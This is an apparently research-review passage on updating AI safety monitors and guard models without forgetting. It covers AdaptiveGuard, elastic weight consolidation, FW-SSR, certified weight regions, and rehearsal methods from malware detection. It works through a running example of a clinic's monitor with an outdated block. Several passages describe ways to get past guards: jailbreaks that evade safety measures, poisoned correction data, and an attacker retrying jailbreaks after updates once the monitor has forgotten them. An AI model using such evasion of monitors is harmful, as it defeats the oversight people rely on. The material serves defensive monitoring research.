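*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a monitor as it would be used in deployment. The team updated two sizes of Llama Guard 3, and a much smaller guard of their own built on GPT-2, on jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past safety measures. For each of ten attacks, the team trained the guards on roughly 50 prompts, one at a time, and retested them after every update on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. The larger Llama Guard finished with an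 F1 score between 77% and 81%, depending on the attack. The small guard finished between 85% and 86%, and its score moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. When the team trained all of the small guard's weights instead of using LoRA, it finished at 80% but still caught every held-out jailbreak.

Those scores are less reassuring than they look, because every prompt in the updates was unsafe, which trained the guards only to flag more. A guard that flagged all 954 prompts would catch every unsafe one, and 67% of its flags would be right. If "unsafe" counts as the positive class, its F1 score would be 80.3%, almost the same as the score after full fine-tuning. The false positive rate would show whether the fully fine-tuned guard had kept most of what it had learned or was flagging nearly everything.

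The guards were also reset to their starting weights before each new attack, so the main experiment covers about 50 updates rather than a long deployment. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues trained one guard on all ten attacks in sequence, but tested it each time only on the attack it had just learned, so it is unclear whether the guard still caught the first attack after learning the tenth.

### Elastic weight consolidation

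The repair that Hossain and colleagues propose adapts elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known form of regularization. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from probability theory. Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ learns an old task A from data $D_A$, and then a new task B from independent data $D_B$. Ideally, training would find the weights that are most probable given both datasets. Bayes' rule gives

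$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the ordinary loss on task B. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect training. All the relevant information about task A is in the middle term, the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data.

Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$, the weights at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, and if we ignore interactions between weights, the loss to minimise becomes

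$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much the old task counts. Each term in the sum acts like a spring with stiffness $F_i$, pulling one weight back to its old value.

$F_i$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$. As van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines it,

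$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

$F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs on old inputs are to weight $i$. To compute it, we take an old input and draw a label using the probabilities that the trained model assigns. We then square the rate at which the log probability of that label changes with weight $i$, and average the result over labels and inputs.

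Consider a model with two weights whose old optimum is (1, 1), with $F=(10, 0.1)$ and $\lambda=1$. The new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, which on its own would pull both weights to 0. At the minimum of the combined loss, the derivative for each weight is zero:

$$\theta_i+F_i(\theta_i-1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta_i=\frac{F_i}{1+F_i}$$

The weights end at 10/11 and 0.1/1.1, or about (0.91, 0.09). The first weight, which mattered to the old task, barely moves, while the second moves nearly all the way to its new optimum.

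Spreading the same total stiffness evenly, with 5.05 on each weight, gives a worse result on both tasks. Both weights end at 0.83, the loss on the new task is 0.70 instead of 0.42, and the estimated loss on the old task is 0.14 instead of 0.08. Similarly, when Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, an equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the next task properly. EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the next task.

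Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has worked less well on language models. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. When the task was school mathematics, attacks on the model succeeded 66.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.8% with EWC. When the task was programming, EWC cut the attack success rate from 46.4% to 8.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on a coding test from 20.7 to 8.5. A rehearsal method, which stored a few hundred old prompts with the original model's outputs, kept attack success at 0.5% on both tasks and lowered task performance by less than three points.

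EWC's poor results may come partly from how people implement it. On a benchmark of small images, van de Ven measured 84.9% accuracy when computing $F$ exactly, 83.4% with a shortcut that popular software libraries use, and 69.5% without EWC. The best $\lambda$ also varied widely between implementations, in one comparison by orders of magnitude, so a value copied from another paper may be far too low or too high.

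But EWC may have a more basic limit. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, argue that it only delays the forgetting of facts. They analysed a simplified one-layer model mathematically, then trained a 160-million-parameter model on invented biographies. EWC slowed the early loss of old facts, but the end result was the same as without it. In the two-weight example, the penalty does change the end point permanently. But a fact depends on many weights, and in their analysis it survives only if all of them are important enough for EWC to hold them firmly. In the example, any old behaviour that needed the second weight to stay near 1 would also be lost.

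### How FW-SSR works

Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR), from Hossain and colleagues, penalises changes in the guard's internal states instead of its weights. They consider EWC incompatible with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed, although Alssum and colleagues used the two together.

The method starts by finding a safety subspace, a small set of directions in the guard's internal states. The developer runs the 80 probe prompts through the original guard and records its states at several layers. The developer then subtracts the harmful group's average from the harmful prompts' states, does the same for the harmless group, and adds 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 5. Singular value decomposition finds the 32 directions along which the combined data vary most. The extra copies make the harmful-versus-harmless direction dominate.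 Most of the other directions reflect differences between prompts in the same group, so it's not obvious that they have much to do with safety.

During fine-tuning, the guard processes probe prompts alongside the new examples. The penalty measures how far its states have moved from the original guard's within the subspace:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FW-SSR}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_\ell\left\lVert\hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell\big(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big)\right\rVert^2$$

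Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, $\theta_0$ are the original weights, the rows of $U_\ell$ are the 32 directions, $\hat F_\ell$ weights each direction separately, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. States can change freely outside the subspace.

The weights $\hat F_\ell$ come from the average squared size of the guard's states along each direction, rescaled to average 1 and updated every 50 steps. The paper calls this an approximation to Fisher information, but the calculation doesn't use the derivative of the output. A direction can therefore get a large weight because states tend to be large along it, even if the verdict doesn't depend on it.

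The last component adjusts the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, which starts at 0.1. Every 20 steps, the method computes the cosine $s$ between the gradient of the task loss and the gradient of the penalty. It is +1 when both push the weights the same way and −1 when they push in opposite directions. The rule first proposes $\lambda(1-s/2)$, then moves only 5% of the way there. Combining the two steps gives

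$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,(1-0.025\,s)$$

So the penalty gets stronger when learning the task would disturb the safety subspace. But each adjustment changes it by at most 2.5%, and there are only nine adjustments in about 188 updates. Even under constant, total conflict, $\lambda$ would rise only from 0.1 to 0.125. A fixed penalty would probably have worked about as well.

With FW-SSR, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning, compared with none without it, and its CKA with the original was 0.98. Refusals rose from 15% to 25% for Llama Guard and from 5% to 20% for WildGuard, gains of only two and three prompts. In the larger WildGuard test, attack success fell to 3.6%, below the original model's 9.2%. It fell from 40% to 0% for malware and hacking but rose from 0% to 10% for physical harm, an increase that Hossain and colleagues attribute to too few probe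 prompts on that subject. The clinics' privacy rule would therefore need its own prompts in the probe set, or the penalty might not protect it.

The paper doesn't show which parts of FW-SSR produced the gains. It announces ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, but contains none. It also doesn't compare FW-SSR with EWC or plain rehearsal. The comparison with rehearsal matters because FW-SSR keeps old inputs and trains on them at every step, much like the rehearsal method that did so well for Alssum and colleagues. The paper also doesn't specify whether the 20 test prompts were separate from the probe prompts used in training.

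### Why the penalties also protect outdated fixes

Suppose the first weight in the two-weight example supports the clinics' privacy rule. It should stay near 1, and EWC keeps it at 0.91. Suppose instead that it supports the converter block, and the new loss comes from June's converter calls, labelled "allow". The equation is the same, so the weight still ends at 0.91 and the monitor keeps blocking a safe tool. Reducing $\lambda$ to about 0.011 would let the weight fall to 0.1, but it would also make any equally important weight that supported the privacy rule just as easy to overwrite.

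$F$ measures what the old behaviour depended on, but not whether that behaviour is still right. The exact version takes its labels from the model's own predictions, so it doesn't use the correct labels at all. A common substitute uses the labels in the old training data, which are all "block" for converter calls.

$F$ can even give more weight to the outdated fix, because it averages over old inputs. A month of the clinics' logged actions would contain about 4,400 converter calls and two attempted leaks of health records. If the clinics computed $F$ from that log, the converter block would contribute 2,200 times as much to it as the privacy rule, other things being equal.

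Confidence matters too. For a monitor with two verdicts, each input's contribution to $F_i$ simplifies to

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of "block" and $z$ is the monitor's score before it becomes a probability. The first factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A rule that the monitor applies with near certainty therefore tends to get less protection per case than one it is unsure about.

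In principle, FW-SSR's adjustable strength makes things worse. If the probe set includes converter calls from February, the new "allow" cases will conflict with the penalty, and $\lambda$ will rise. Raising $\lambda$ is a sensible response to Alpaca, but after the patch it further protects the behaviour that the clinics want to change.

Poisoned data and a legitimate policy change can look the same unless someone supplies information about where the new examples came from. Alssum and colleagues also mixed harmful answers into the fine-tuning data, directly contradicting the model's safety training. One regularization method, which keeps the model's internal states on new inputs close to the original model's, held attack success to 2.7% when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, but attack success jumped to 55.6% when a fifth was. This is a serious failure in a chat model, but when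 a monitor has an outdated block, the operator wants it to give way to enough contrary examples.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, tested retention and updating together, though on facts rather than verdicts. They trained T5, an older language model, on recent news and scored lasting facts, such as birthplaces, separately from facts that had changed, such as a footballer's current club. Ordinary training cut accuracy on lasting facts from 24.2% to 12.9% and raised accuracy on changed facts from 1.6% to 10.2%. With RecAdam, a relative of EWC whose penalty weakens as training proceeds, accuracy ended at 13.2% on lasting facts and 12.6% on changed ones. The penalty didn't hinder updating, but it barely protected the lasting facts. Rehearsal scored 13.9% on lasting facts and only 6.5% on changed ones.

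After the patch, the monitor must allow ordinary converter calls while still blocking those that send patient charts outside. Even a perfectly chosen penalty may not be enough to teach it that distinction. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, show that regularization alone can't teach a classifier to distinguish classes that it learned in different rounds of training. Their setting adds new classes in each round, whereas a monitor usually keeps the same two labels. But a monitor that saw the leaks in January and the harmless calls in June could have similar trouble, which is another reason to include current "block" cases in each batch.

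An operator can decide which corrections still apply. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a series of tasks can have separate penalties or one merged penalty. With separate penalties, the clinics could delete February's when they install the patch, although this would also remove protection from anything else the monitor learned in February. They would need to store a copy of the weights and a full set of $F$ values for every batch. They could instead recompute $F$ without the converter calls, but then they would have to keep the old cases, which EWC normally makes unnecessary. With FW-SSR, someone would have to remove the outdated prompts from the probe set and rebuild the subspace. Some versions of EWC let every penalty fade with age, which avoids the decision but weakens protection for both the privacy rule and the converter block.

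## A hate-speech classifier updated inside a certified region

Even with EWC, new examples can move important weights if they push hard enough. *Provably Safe Model Updates* sets a hard limit instead. It finds a range for each weight and proves that accuracy on the old task stays above a chosen floor while every weight is inside its range. Because the proof doesn't depend on the new data, even a batch of poisoned corrections can't bring accuracy below the floor.

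The proof also comes before the update, so an operator doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation after every correction. The paper cites guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that lets medical device makers plan model updates if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

### Building the region

A locally invariant domain is a connected region $T$ of weight settings that contains the current weights and keeps the expected error on the old task at or below $\delta$:

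$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\phi(\theta',x,y)\right]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\theta'\in T$$

In the experiments, $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $\delta=0.1$ means at least 90% accuracy. A region containing only the current weights is valid but allows no learning, so the team looks for the largest valid region it can find.

Regions of arbitrary shape are intractable, so the team uses boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. To check a box, the team runs old examples through the network with intervals in place of single numbers. For example, a weight between 1 and 2 multiplied by an input of 3 gives a result between 3 and 6. Common activation functions never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying the function to both ends of an interval gives the next interval. At the output, the team compares the lowest possible score for the right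 label with the highest possible score for each wrong one. If the right label's score is still higher, no setting of the weights in the box can get that example wrong. The check takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

The search for a large box solves

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ |T(\alpha)|+\lambda\left(\delta-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i)\right)$$

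where $\alpha$ contains the limits, $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box, and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst-case error from the interval check. When a box breaks the floor, $\lambda$ grows and pushes the limits back in. Accuracy jumps as verdicts flip, which gives the search no gradient to follow, so the search uses the probability of the right label instead. The team then certifies the finished box with true accuracy.

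Maximizing the box's size was an imperfect goal. The search kept growing the box by widening the ranges of weights that barely affect the output, but the boxes that left the most room for the next task appeared early. The team therefore stops the search early and saves several boxes, each with its own certificate.

Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that after each step the algorithm moves any weight outside its range to the nearest limit. Once the network has learned the second task, the team computes a box for that task and keeps only the overlap of the two boxes. Every setting of the weights in the overlap meets both floors. The overlap can only shrink as tasks accumulate, so a long series of corrections may leave little room to learn.

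### An example with two weights

Suppose the clinics' monitor rates each action from 0 to 1 on two features. The first, $x_1$, is how much the action resembles sending health records outside, and the second, $x_2$, is how much it resembles a converter call. The monitor blocks an action when $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2\ge 1$, and its current weights are (2, 2). The clinics require the right verdict on three cases:

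| Case | $(x_1,x_2)$ | Verdict | What the box must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records sent outside | (1, 0) | block | lower limit of $\theta_1$ at least 1 |
| Converter call | (0, 1) | block | lower limit of $\theta_2$ at least 1 |
| Ordinary email | (0.2, 0.2) | allow | upper limits add up to less than 5 |

The box with the largest area runs from 1 to just under 2.5 on both weights.

In June the clinics train on converter calls labelled "allow", which would change the weights to (0.7, 0.3). Without the box, a leak of health records would then score 0.7 and go through. Clipping moves the weights to (1, 1), where the leak scores exactly 1 and the monitor still blocks it. But the converter call also scores 1, so the monitor keeps blocking a safe tool.

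### Tests on images

The team compared its method with ordinary training, EWC and two other methods. One of these two, learning without forgetting, comes from the paper of the same name (Li and Hoiem, 2016). Before training on new examples, the developer records the old model's outputs on them. Training then rewards the model for matching the new labels and for reproducing the recorded outputs, so the developer needs no old data. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new examples may represent the old task poorly.

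For the clinics, this method would protect the wrong outputs, because the June batch contains only converter calls. The recorded outputs would include February's "block" verdicts and nothing about health records. If the old monitor gave "block" a probability of 0.98, and training weighted both goals equally under plain cross-entropy, the probability of "block" would settle at 0.49.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced the other method, InterContiNet, which is the direct predecessor of the certified boxes. InterContiNet first trains the centre of each weight's interval, then shrinks the intervals until worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of ordinary accuracy. In one example, the network had 95.3% accuracy on its first task and the share was 95%, so the floor was about 90.5%. Each later box has to fit inside the one before. InterContiNet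 accepts any box that meets the threshold, whereas the newer method tries to find a large one.

Both papers used Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs that the network learns in sequence. In the version most like monitoring, the network always answers "odd" or "even" while the digits change, which is input drift. In the 2022 tests of this version, average accuracy was 77.8% for InterContiNet, 76.9% for EWC and 82.8% for learning without forgetting. A network trained on all the digits together scored 99.0%, so learning in sequence lowered accuracy by at least 16 percentage points for all three methods.

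On the same version, *Provably Safe Model Updates* reports average accuracy competitive with the other methods and better retention of the first pair. InterContiNet's intervals tended to collapse. The team also tested on Split-CIFAR, a similar benchmark of photographs, and certified only a small classifier on top of a pretrained network. The paper reports that its method matched or beat the uncertified methods across its benchmarks.

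A harder version of Split-MNIST requires the network to tell apart all the digits it has seen so far. In this version, an unmodified box left the weights so little room to change that accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. Freezing a few of the weights that mattered most to the old digits raised this to 39% at best. The most effective method used a small sample of the new digits to find which weights the new task needed, then froze most of the others. It reached 73%, although results varied widely between runs. A monitor's operator could usually use this method, because they already have the new corrections before computing the box.

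The certificates also took time. Learning two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with the new method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training.

### The hate-speech updates

The hate-speech test used text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage) from five language models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The team left these models unchanged and trained a single linear layer on each one's embeddings to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

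The team then computed a box for the linear layer, with a minimum balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless comments. (A classifier that flags nothing would score well on plain accuracy, because most comments are harmless.) Finally, the team updated each classifier on one of five other datasets: Twitter Hate Speech, Civil Comments, SBIC, Hatemoji (hate expressed with emoji), and HateCheck (tests for specific weaknesses in hate-speech detectors).

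For every combination of embedding model and dataset, the certified region guaranteed a non-trivial minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, often high enough to preserve much of the classifier's original performance. Staying inside the region sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new dataset, but in other cases the classifier matched or beat the baseline. Updating an English sentiment classifier on other languages gave comparable results.

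The box's effect on new-task accuracy is hard to judge, because the hate-speech baseline always used one embedding model, M2-BERT. A certified classifier built on better embeddings could beat that baseline even if the box had lowered its accuracy a lot. The paper also describes the baseline as unconstrained in one place and as trained with EWC in another. A cleaner test would update the same layer on the same embeddings, with and without clipping.

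These results are relevant to durable constraints. The floor protects Jigsaw's labels as they stand, and no classifier in the test had to unlearn one.

### Where the guarantee stops

Interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper, because interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of the same value as independent. If a hidden value $h$ lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts $h-h$ between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0. Such errors compound from layer to layer, so the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen.

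Using a single linear layer on fixed embeddings mostly avoids this problem, which probably explains why the language experiments worked. It also limits what the experiments show, because the certificate does not cover updates to the embedding model and no longer holds if the provider changes that model. Fine-tuning a guard model like Llama Guard usually changes many layers.

Researchers are looking for ways around this. *InTAct* (2025) protects ranges of neuron activity one layer at a time, because bounds that run through the whole network are too cautious. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) sought a guarantee for each protected fact when a language model trains with LoRA. It tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log probability between the right answer and the strongest alternative. In the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight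 change about 18 times larger than any for which the researchers had validated their approximation, and five predictions of forgetting failed on new data. They could still bound the chance that a margin would first reach a boundary near zero, which may be useful as an early warning.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of inputs that the operator sampled. A floor computed from emailed spreadsheets doesn't apply to photographs of patient charts. Even for spreadsheets, a finite sample leaves some uncertainty. For $N$ independent cases and confidence $1-\beta$, the team subtracts

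$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

from the accuracy certified on the sample. At 99% confidence, that is 4.8 percentage points for 1,000 cases. The clinics see about 24 attempted leaks a year, which gives 31 points. A box that kept all 24 verdicts correct would guarantee only 69% accuracy on leaks in general, or about 83% with an exact binomial calculation. The cases must also be ones that nobody used to train the monitor or choose the box. The paper calls for held-out data, but its pseudocode passes the same dataset to training and to the search.

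### Floors for named corrections

An average floor, like an average forgetting score, can hide the loss of the privacy rule. Balanced accuracy wouldn't help much, because converter calls far outnumber leaks among the blocked actions. The privacy rule needs its own floor, which the framework allows because its version with stored examples sets a separate limit $\delta_i$ for each task.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) go further in *SAFEADAPT* and certify every named case. They trained agents to move around small grids with hazards such as holes in ice, and listed every position where some move was unsafe. Their box must keep the agent's preferred move safe in all of those positions. If $k$ moves are safe, a combined probability above $k/(k+1)$ is enough, because at least one safe move then has a probability above $1/(k+1)$ and every unsafe move has a probability below it. For a monitor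 with one right verdict, it is enough to give that verdict a probability above 0.5.

After the agents adapted to a second ice grid, ordinary training kept 88% of the listed positions safe and EWC kept 94%. But only 10% of complete runs on the old grid stayed safe with ordinary training, and 60% with EWC. The certified agents kept every position and every run safe. They learned the new grid as well as the other agents did, though on larger grids they learned the new task slightly less well. The clinics could certify a list of known leaks in the same way, but they can't list every possible leak as one can list the squares of a grid.

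None of these experiments retired a constraint, so the procedure for doing so is inferred from how the method works. Unlike a penalty, a hard floor can't be outweighed, so no number of "allow" labels will release the converter. Someone has to remove the February cases from the constraints and compute a new box.

In the two-weight example, the clinics would replace the converter row with a patient chart sent outside through the converter. The chart has features (1, 1), and the monitor must still block it. The largest box around the current weights (1, 1) now runs from 1 to just under 3 for $\theta_1$ and from 0 to just under 2 for $\theta_2$. Clipping the same proposal, (0.7, 0.3), to this box gives (1, 0.3). An ordinary converter call then scores 0.3 and goes through. The emailed records score 1 and the chart scores 1.3, so the monitor blocks both.

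The clinics must also discard the old box. If they followed the usual procedure and kept only the overlap, the lower limit for $\theta_2$ would stay at 1 and the converter would stay blocked. To rebuild the box, they need either the cases behind every surviving correction or a saved box for each of those corrections.

Removing the constraint allows the verdict to change, but the monitor still needs the June examples to change it. Certified unlearning might be another way to change the verdict. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) develops a theory, under smoothness assumptions about the loss, for approximating the model that training would have produced without a deleted task. This might be enough for the converter if the monitor allowed ordinary calls before February. But if a policy revision reversed a rule that the monitor had followed from the start, the operator would still have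 to teach it the new verdict.

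## Malware detectors that keep old samples for retraining

Rehearsal puts old cases back into the training data, rather than limiting how far an update can move a monitor's weights, as penalties and certified boxes do. The best evidence on rehearsal comes from malware detection, where companies were updating classifiers against changing threats long before alignment monitors were in use. AV-TEST, a security-testing institute, counts about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Retraining on all of them soon takes too much compute, but a detector that trains only on the latest samples forgets older ones.

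### Old malware that works again

Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025), in *MADAR*, describe how an attacker could exploit this forgetting in what they call a retrograde malware attack. A company updates its detector only on new samples, so the detector gradually stops recognising older malware. The attacker then releases an old program again, perhaps slightly modified, and the detector misses it.

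They didn't stage the attack, but their data show why it could work. In EMBER, a collection of a million Windows programs mostly from 2018, the January samples include 913 malware families (groups of programs that share code). Only 551 of those families appear in February, so an update using only February's samples would include no examples of the other 362. In *RETROFIT*, He, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that three years of such updates to an Android malware detector lowered its F1 score on older samples to below 0.7, although it still did well on recent threats.

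An attacker could try the same thing on an alignment monitor by saving jailbreaks the monitor has learned to block and retrying them after each update. The guard tests by Yang and colleagues do not show whether this would work.

Antivirus products also store signatures, which are exact fingerprints of known malware and don't depend on the classifier's weights. But they fail when someone slightly modifies the malware, as Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. A list of exact past cases would help the clinics even less, because no two emails to the billing consultant are identical.

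### The buffer, the sampling rule and the mixing ratio

An operator who uses rehearsal has to decide how many old cases to keep, how to choose them, and how many to mix into each batch of new ones.

The simplest sampling rule is to choose at random. Suppose the clinics have a log of 1,000,000 past cases, which takes them about 100 working days to accumulate, and keep 1,000 of them. The log includes 50 examples of the privacy rule. On average, the buffer will contain

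$$50\times\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.05$$

of these examples, and the probability that it contains none is

$$(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 0.95$$

So about 19 times out of 20, rehearsal would do nothing for the privacy rule. The buffer would need about 58,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including even one example of the rule. Drawing a new sample of 1,000 before each monthly update would help somewhat, but the rule would still have only a 45% chance of appearing at all in a year.

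A reserved quota fixes this without making the buffer larger. If the clinics have 50 corrections and reserve 20 places for each, every update will include 20 examples of the privacy rule. New traffic can supply the ordinary cases. The clinics need to record which correction each case belongs to.

The mixing ratio determines how often the monitor sees those examples. If half of each 32-case batch comes from the buffer, a privacy example appears about once every three batches. If a tenth comes from the buffer, a privacy example appears about once every 16 batches.

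But the quota also reserves 20 places in the buffer for blocked converter calls. After the patch, converter calls labelled "allow" make up 2% of new traffic, and those labelled "block" make up 2% of the buffer. If training draws equally from both, the two labels appear equally often, and under cross-entropy the monitor's predicted probability of "block" converges to 0.5. If only a tenth of each batch comes from the buffer, the probability falls to 0.1. Using fewer old samples therefore makes the monitor more likely to allow the converter, but it also gives the monitor less training on the privacy rule.

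### How MADAR chooses samples

Rahman and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the malware part of the buffer among families. Proportional budgeting gives a family with $|X_f|$ of the $|X_{\text{mal}}|$ malware samples

$$\frac{|X_f|}{|X_{\text{mal}}|}\,\beta_M$$

of the $\beta_M$ places. Equal budgeting gives every family the same number. Proportional budgeting would give the clinics' privacy rule 0.05 places, just like random sampling, so only equal budgeting works as a quota.

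Within each family, MADAR picks half typical samples and half unusual ones, because a family often forms several scattered clusters. It finds the unusual ones with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points and flags samples that end up alone after only a few splits.

The table shows average accuracy across the updates, with the best version of MADAR in each row.

| Task and number of replayed samples | No replay | Random replay | MADAR | Full retraining |
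|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, malicious or not, 50,000 | 94.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| Windows, malicious or not, 200,000 | 93.1% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Windows, which of up to 100 families, 100 | 26.5% | 51.9% | 68.0% | 86.5% |
| Windows, which of up to 100 families, 20,000 | 26.5% | 84.6% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| Android, which of five families, 20,000 | 74.5% | 95.2% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

MADAR's most impressive result is in the last row, where it nearly matched full retraining on about 250,000 samples from AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps. But this was the easiest task, because the classifier was given the group of five families that each program came from. A monitor's job is closer to the tasks in the first two rows, where random replay did about as well as MADAR. Careful selection helped most when the buffer was tiny.

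In malware detection, equal budgeting did slightly worse than proportional budgeting (95.5% against 96.0% on Windows with 200,000 samples). Rahman and colleagues explain that small families use up places and add little coverage. That is a good reason to avoid quotas if the goal is average accuracy, which hardly changes when a detector forgets a rare family, but not for the clinics, which care about a rule that applies twice a month.

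Average accuracy can also hide missed malware, because about 89% of the Android programs are harmless. The gap between no replay and full retraining is only 2.9 points, but if that gap were all missed malware, it would be more than a quarter of all the malware. Rahman and colleagues write that F1, precision and recall led to the same conclusions, but they don't report those figures.

Badly implemented replay can be worse than none. On the Windows detection task, experience replay, a standard method, scored 80.6% with 1,000 samples and only 70.0% with 400,000, both well below the 93.1% without replay. Replaying 400,000 samples drawn at random from the full pool scored 96.0%, so the problem was probably how experience replay mixed or trained on the old samples, though the paper doesn't explain the low scores.

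MADAR saves training time but not storage. It keeps every past sample in a pool and selects from that pool again before each update, so the clinics would have to keep their whole log.

### Generated samples and merged models

Retention and sharing rules can prevent security companies from reusing old samples, as He and colleagues note. *MalCL* (Park, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore replays generated samples, which are lists of numbers describing a program's features, not working malware.

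They use a generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other. A generator produces fake samples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In the best version, the generator learns to make the average fake sample look like the average real one inside the discriminator, by minimising

$$\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D^{(f)}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D^{(f)}(G(z))\big]\right\rVert$$

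where $D^{(f)}$ is the discriminator's middle layer and $G(z)$ is the sample generated from random noise $z$. The malware classifier then processes the generated samples. For each family, the system keeps those whose internal states are closest to the family's average, labels them as that family, and mixes them into the next round of training.

Park and colleagues tested MalCL on 100 Windows malware families, starting with 50 and adding five in each of ten updates. Its average accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 27.5% for training only on new data and 88.7% for full retraining. Two earlier generative methods, designed for images, scored about 27%, no better than training only on new data. A version of MalCL that chose samples close to the overall average, instead of each family's average, replayed only a few families, so generated samples also need per-family quotas.

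MalCL's accuracy rose to 74% when training started with the 50 largest families, but a monitor's operator can't choose the order in which problems appear. On the same benchmark, MADAR scored 68.0% with 100 real samples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two papers used different classifiers and MADAR could choose its samples from a full archive. Still, an operator who is legally allowed to keep real cases should probably do so.

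A generator also makes outdated corrections harder to remove. If the clinics had trained one in March, it would keep producing converter calls labelled "block". The clinics would have no stored entry to delete, so they would have to filter the generator's output or retrain it.

Another option is to replay nothing. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, train on the new data and then average the old and new weights. For each layer $\ell$,

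$$\theta^{(\ell)}=(1-\lambda_\ell)\,\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{old}}+\lambda_\ell\,\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}$$

Layers that changed more during training get a smaller $\lambda_\ell$, which pulls them back further. This method reached 66.3% on the Windows families, well above MalCL. Its forgetting score was only 0.006, so most of the remaining gap to full retraining (88.5%) probably comes from new families that the model never learned well. For the clinics, averaging would preserve part of the converter block along with everything else.

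He et al. also merge old and new models, but weight each model's prediction by its confidence in the correct label. The old monitor would have very little confidence in "allow", the correct label for a converter call after the patch, so the new model's prediction should outweigh the old one's. This method looks promising for outdated fixes, but the paper doesn't test it on examples whose labels change.

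### Updates that break what used to work

An update can raise average accuracy and still break cases that the previous version got right. Ghiani and colleagues call this security regression when it lets known malware through again. They measure it with the negative flip rate:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

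The negative flip rate is the share of cases that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The positive flip rate is the share that the update fixes. If the previous version was the best so far, the standard forgetting measure equals the negative flip rate minus the positive one. For example, if an update fixes 40 of 1,000 old malware samples and breaks 30, accuracy rises by one point and forgetting is negative, but the detector now misses 30 samples it used to catch.

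One study tested detectors on ELSA, a set of 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, and updated them for every three months of data. When the detector trained only on new data, an average update made it miss 3.17% of past and current malware samples that it had caught before. Synaptic intelligence, a regularization method similar to EWC, did slightly worse at 3.40%. Rehearsal with a buffer of 200 samples reduced the rate to 2.76%, and full retraining reduced it to 1.16%. In a separate test, enlarging the buffer to as many as 1,000 samples cut regressions by nearly half.

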